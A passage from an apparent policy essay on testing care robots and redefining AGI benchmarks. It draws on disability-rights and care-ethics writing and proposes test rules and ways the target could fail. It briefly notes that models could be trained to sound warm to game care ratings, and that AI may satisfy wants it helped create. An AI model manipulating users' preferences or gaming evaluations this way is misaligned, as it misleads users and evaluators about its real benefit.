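But whoever pays for the aide could also use the machine as a reason to cancel the visit at eleven. For a man with few visitors, the aide may be most of the company he has. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots can't meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that using them in aged care would probably reduce human contact.

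*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two cases by defining value as the difference something makes to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Without the robot, no one else would be in the room at six, but a person would be there at eleven. A robot could score the same for the lift both times, so a test of the lift alone doesn't show whether using the robot is a benefit or a loss. Ruan also proposes thresholds below which gains elsewhere don't make up for a shortfall, so extra baths could not compensate for the loss of all human company. The theory has no formula yet, and testers would have to decide where the thresholds lie.

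Many disabled people's organisations object to the word "care". The European Network on Independent Living campaigns for "personal assistance", in which disabled people recruit, train and direct the people who help them. Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities lists personal assistance among the services that support living in the community. On this view, a test should measure whether the man got up when and how he wanted, and an expert's opinion of the lift matters less. Some people might prefer help from a machine when using the toilet and from a person when going out. A benchmark that rewards automating as many hours as possible would not account for that choice.

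Carers and the people they help can also have conflicting interests. In *"Us" and "Them"?* (1991), the disabled writer Jenny Morris criticised feminist research on unpaid carers for leaving out the views of disabled people. A target that counts only the hours a machine saves the family would also leave out those views.

Carers have mixed interests. AARP, which puts a dollar value on family care, also campaigns for a tax credit for working carers. Counting care can lead to money or time off for carers, and doesn't have to lead to automating their work. Shannon Vallor argued in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) that caring for others helps people develop qualities such as empathy, which they may lose if they hand that care over to robots. Vallor also recognised that exhausted carers need support, some of which robots might provide.

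Paid carers have found that machines can add to their work. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a care home that tried a lifting robot called Hug. The staff gave it up within days because wheeling it from room to room took time they wanted to spend with residents. One resident became so attached to Paro, a robotic seal, that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it. Testing whether Hug could lift residents and whether they enjoyed Paro could have missed both problems.

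Measures of care are also easy to game. The US government publishes how often nursing homes give residents antipsychotic drugs, but excludes residents with schizophrenia. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the share of residents with a schizophrenia diagnosis had risen by 70% since 2012, when the government began publishing the figures. An AI company could game a care benchmark more innocently, by training a model to sound warm. Ruan warns that AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that they are better off.

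These objections are stronger against making automated care a goal than against testing it. Companies already sell chatbots to lonely people and are developing household robots, and without tests their customers have to find the failures themselves. Testers should therefore measure whether a machine can safely do the parts of care that can be delegated, and let disabled people, older people and carers choose the tasks. Nobody should set a target for the share of care that machines provide. A better goal would be to reduce the number of people who go without help they want, and surveys of those people would measure this better than any test of a machine.

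### Rewriting the Charter sentence

The Charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A writer who accepts the arguments above might replace that with:

*AI that, in each of four groups of paid and unpaid work, does at least 80% of sampled tasks as well as the median experienced person, without causing serious harm more often.*

The sentence needs a page of rules behind it.

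| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Name | Broad work capability, 2025 edition |
| Scope | Tasks one person could do for another with an equal result, in four groups: paid office work, paid hands-on work, housework and errands, and care |
| Autonomy | The system works for up to a day on one set of instructions and may ask what a new worker would ask |
| Weights | The hours people spent on each activity in 2025 decide how many tasks it supplies to its group |
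| Emergencies | The system must also pass every item on a short list, such as helping a choking child |
| Quality | Judges compare results without knowing who produced them, where possible, and people who receive care help to judge it |
| Excluded | Leisure, and anything whose value depends on who does it, such as a daughter's visit |
| Harms recorded | Serious mistakes, mistakes that reviewers miss, time passed to households, emotional dependence, and loss of skill |
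| Authority | Independent testers certify results, and the public can see every change between editions |

Each group of tasks has its own pass mark, so excellent accounting can't make up for dangerous care. Suppose a system matches experienced people on 88% of office tasks, 12% of hands-on paid tasks and 41% of housework and errands, and nobody has tested it on care. Its developer could make the useful and impressive claim that it had passed for office work, but couldn't use the broader name.

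The 80% pass mark and the choice of four groups are both judgements. At 51%, a system could skip nearly half of each group, while at 99%, a very capable machine could fail because of a few odd tasks. Emergencies have a separate list because people spend few hours on them, so they would otherwise count for little.

The rule on authority fills the gaps that Aguilera Briones found in how OpenAI governs the Charter's definition. A company can propose the wording, but it shouldn't decide alone that its own product meets the definition.

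The limit on harm will be the hardest part to meet. Suppose, hypothetically, that experienced aides seriously injure someone in one bath out of 2,000. Testers would need about 6,000 baths in a row without a serious injury to be 95% confident that a robot's rate was no higher. They couldn't responsibly begin with frail people, so they would have to start with dummies fitted with sensors, then move to healthy volunteers. The care group might be marked "not tested" for years.

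### How the new target could go wrong

| Problem | How it would show |
|---|---|
| The press reports only the office result | Headlines call a system general when it has passed one group |
| Developers train on the test tasks | Scores drop when testers introduce new tasks |
| Developers choose a flattering setup | The standard setup gives a much lower score |
| Judges reward a warm manner | Ratings rise, but systems miss as many unspoken needs as before |
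| Nobody pays for the care tests | The same rows say "not tested" in several editions |
| The weights fix today's habits in place | New time-use surveys no longer match the sample of tasks |
| The certifier depends on the labs for money | Other testers can't reproduce its passes |
| Buyers use a pass to cut human visits | Clients' hours with human carers fall after the purchase |

Testers could find most of these problems in their own records or in the news, but not the last one, which would happen in people's homes after the test. Councils, insurers and care companies know how many hours of human help each client receives, and a certifier could require buyers to publish those figures before and after they bring in a machine. There would still be no record of relatives who stopped visiting because the robot seemed to be providing enough care.
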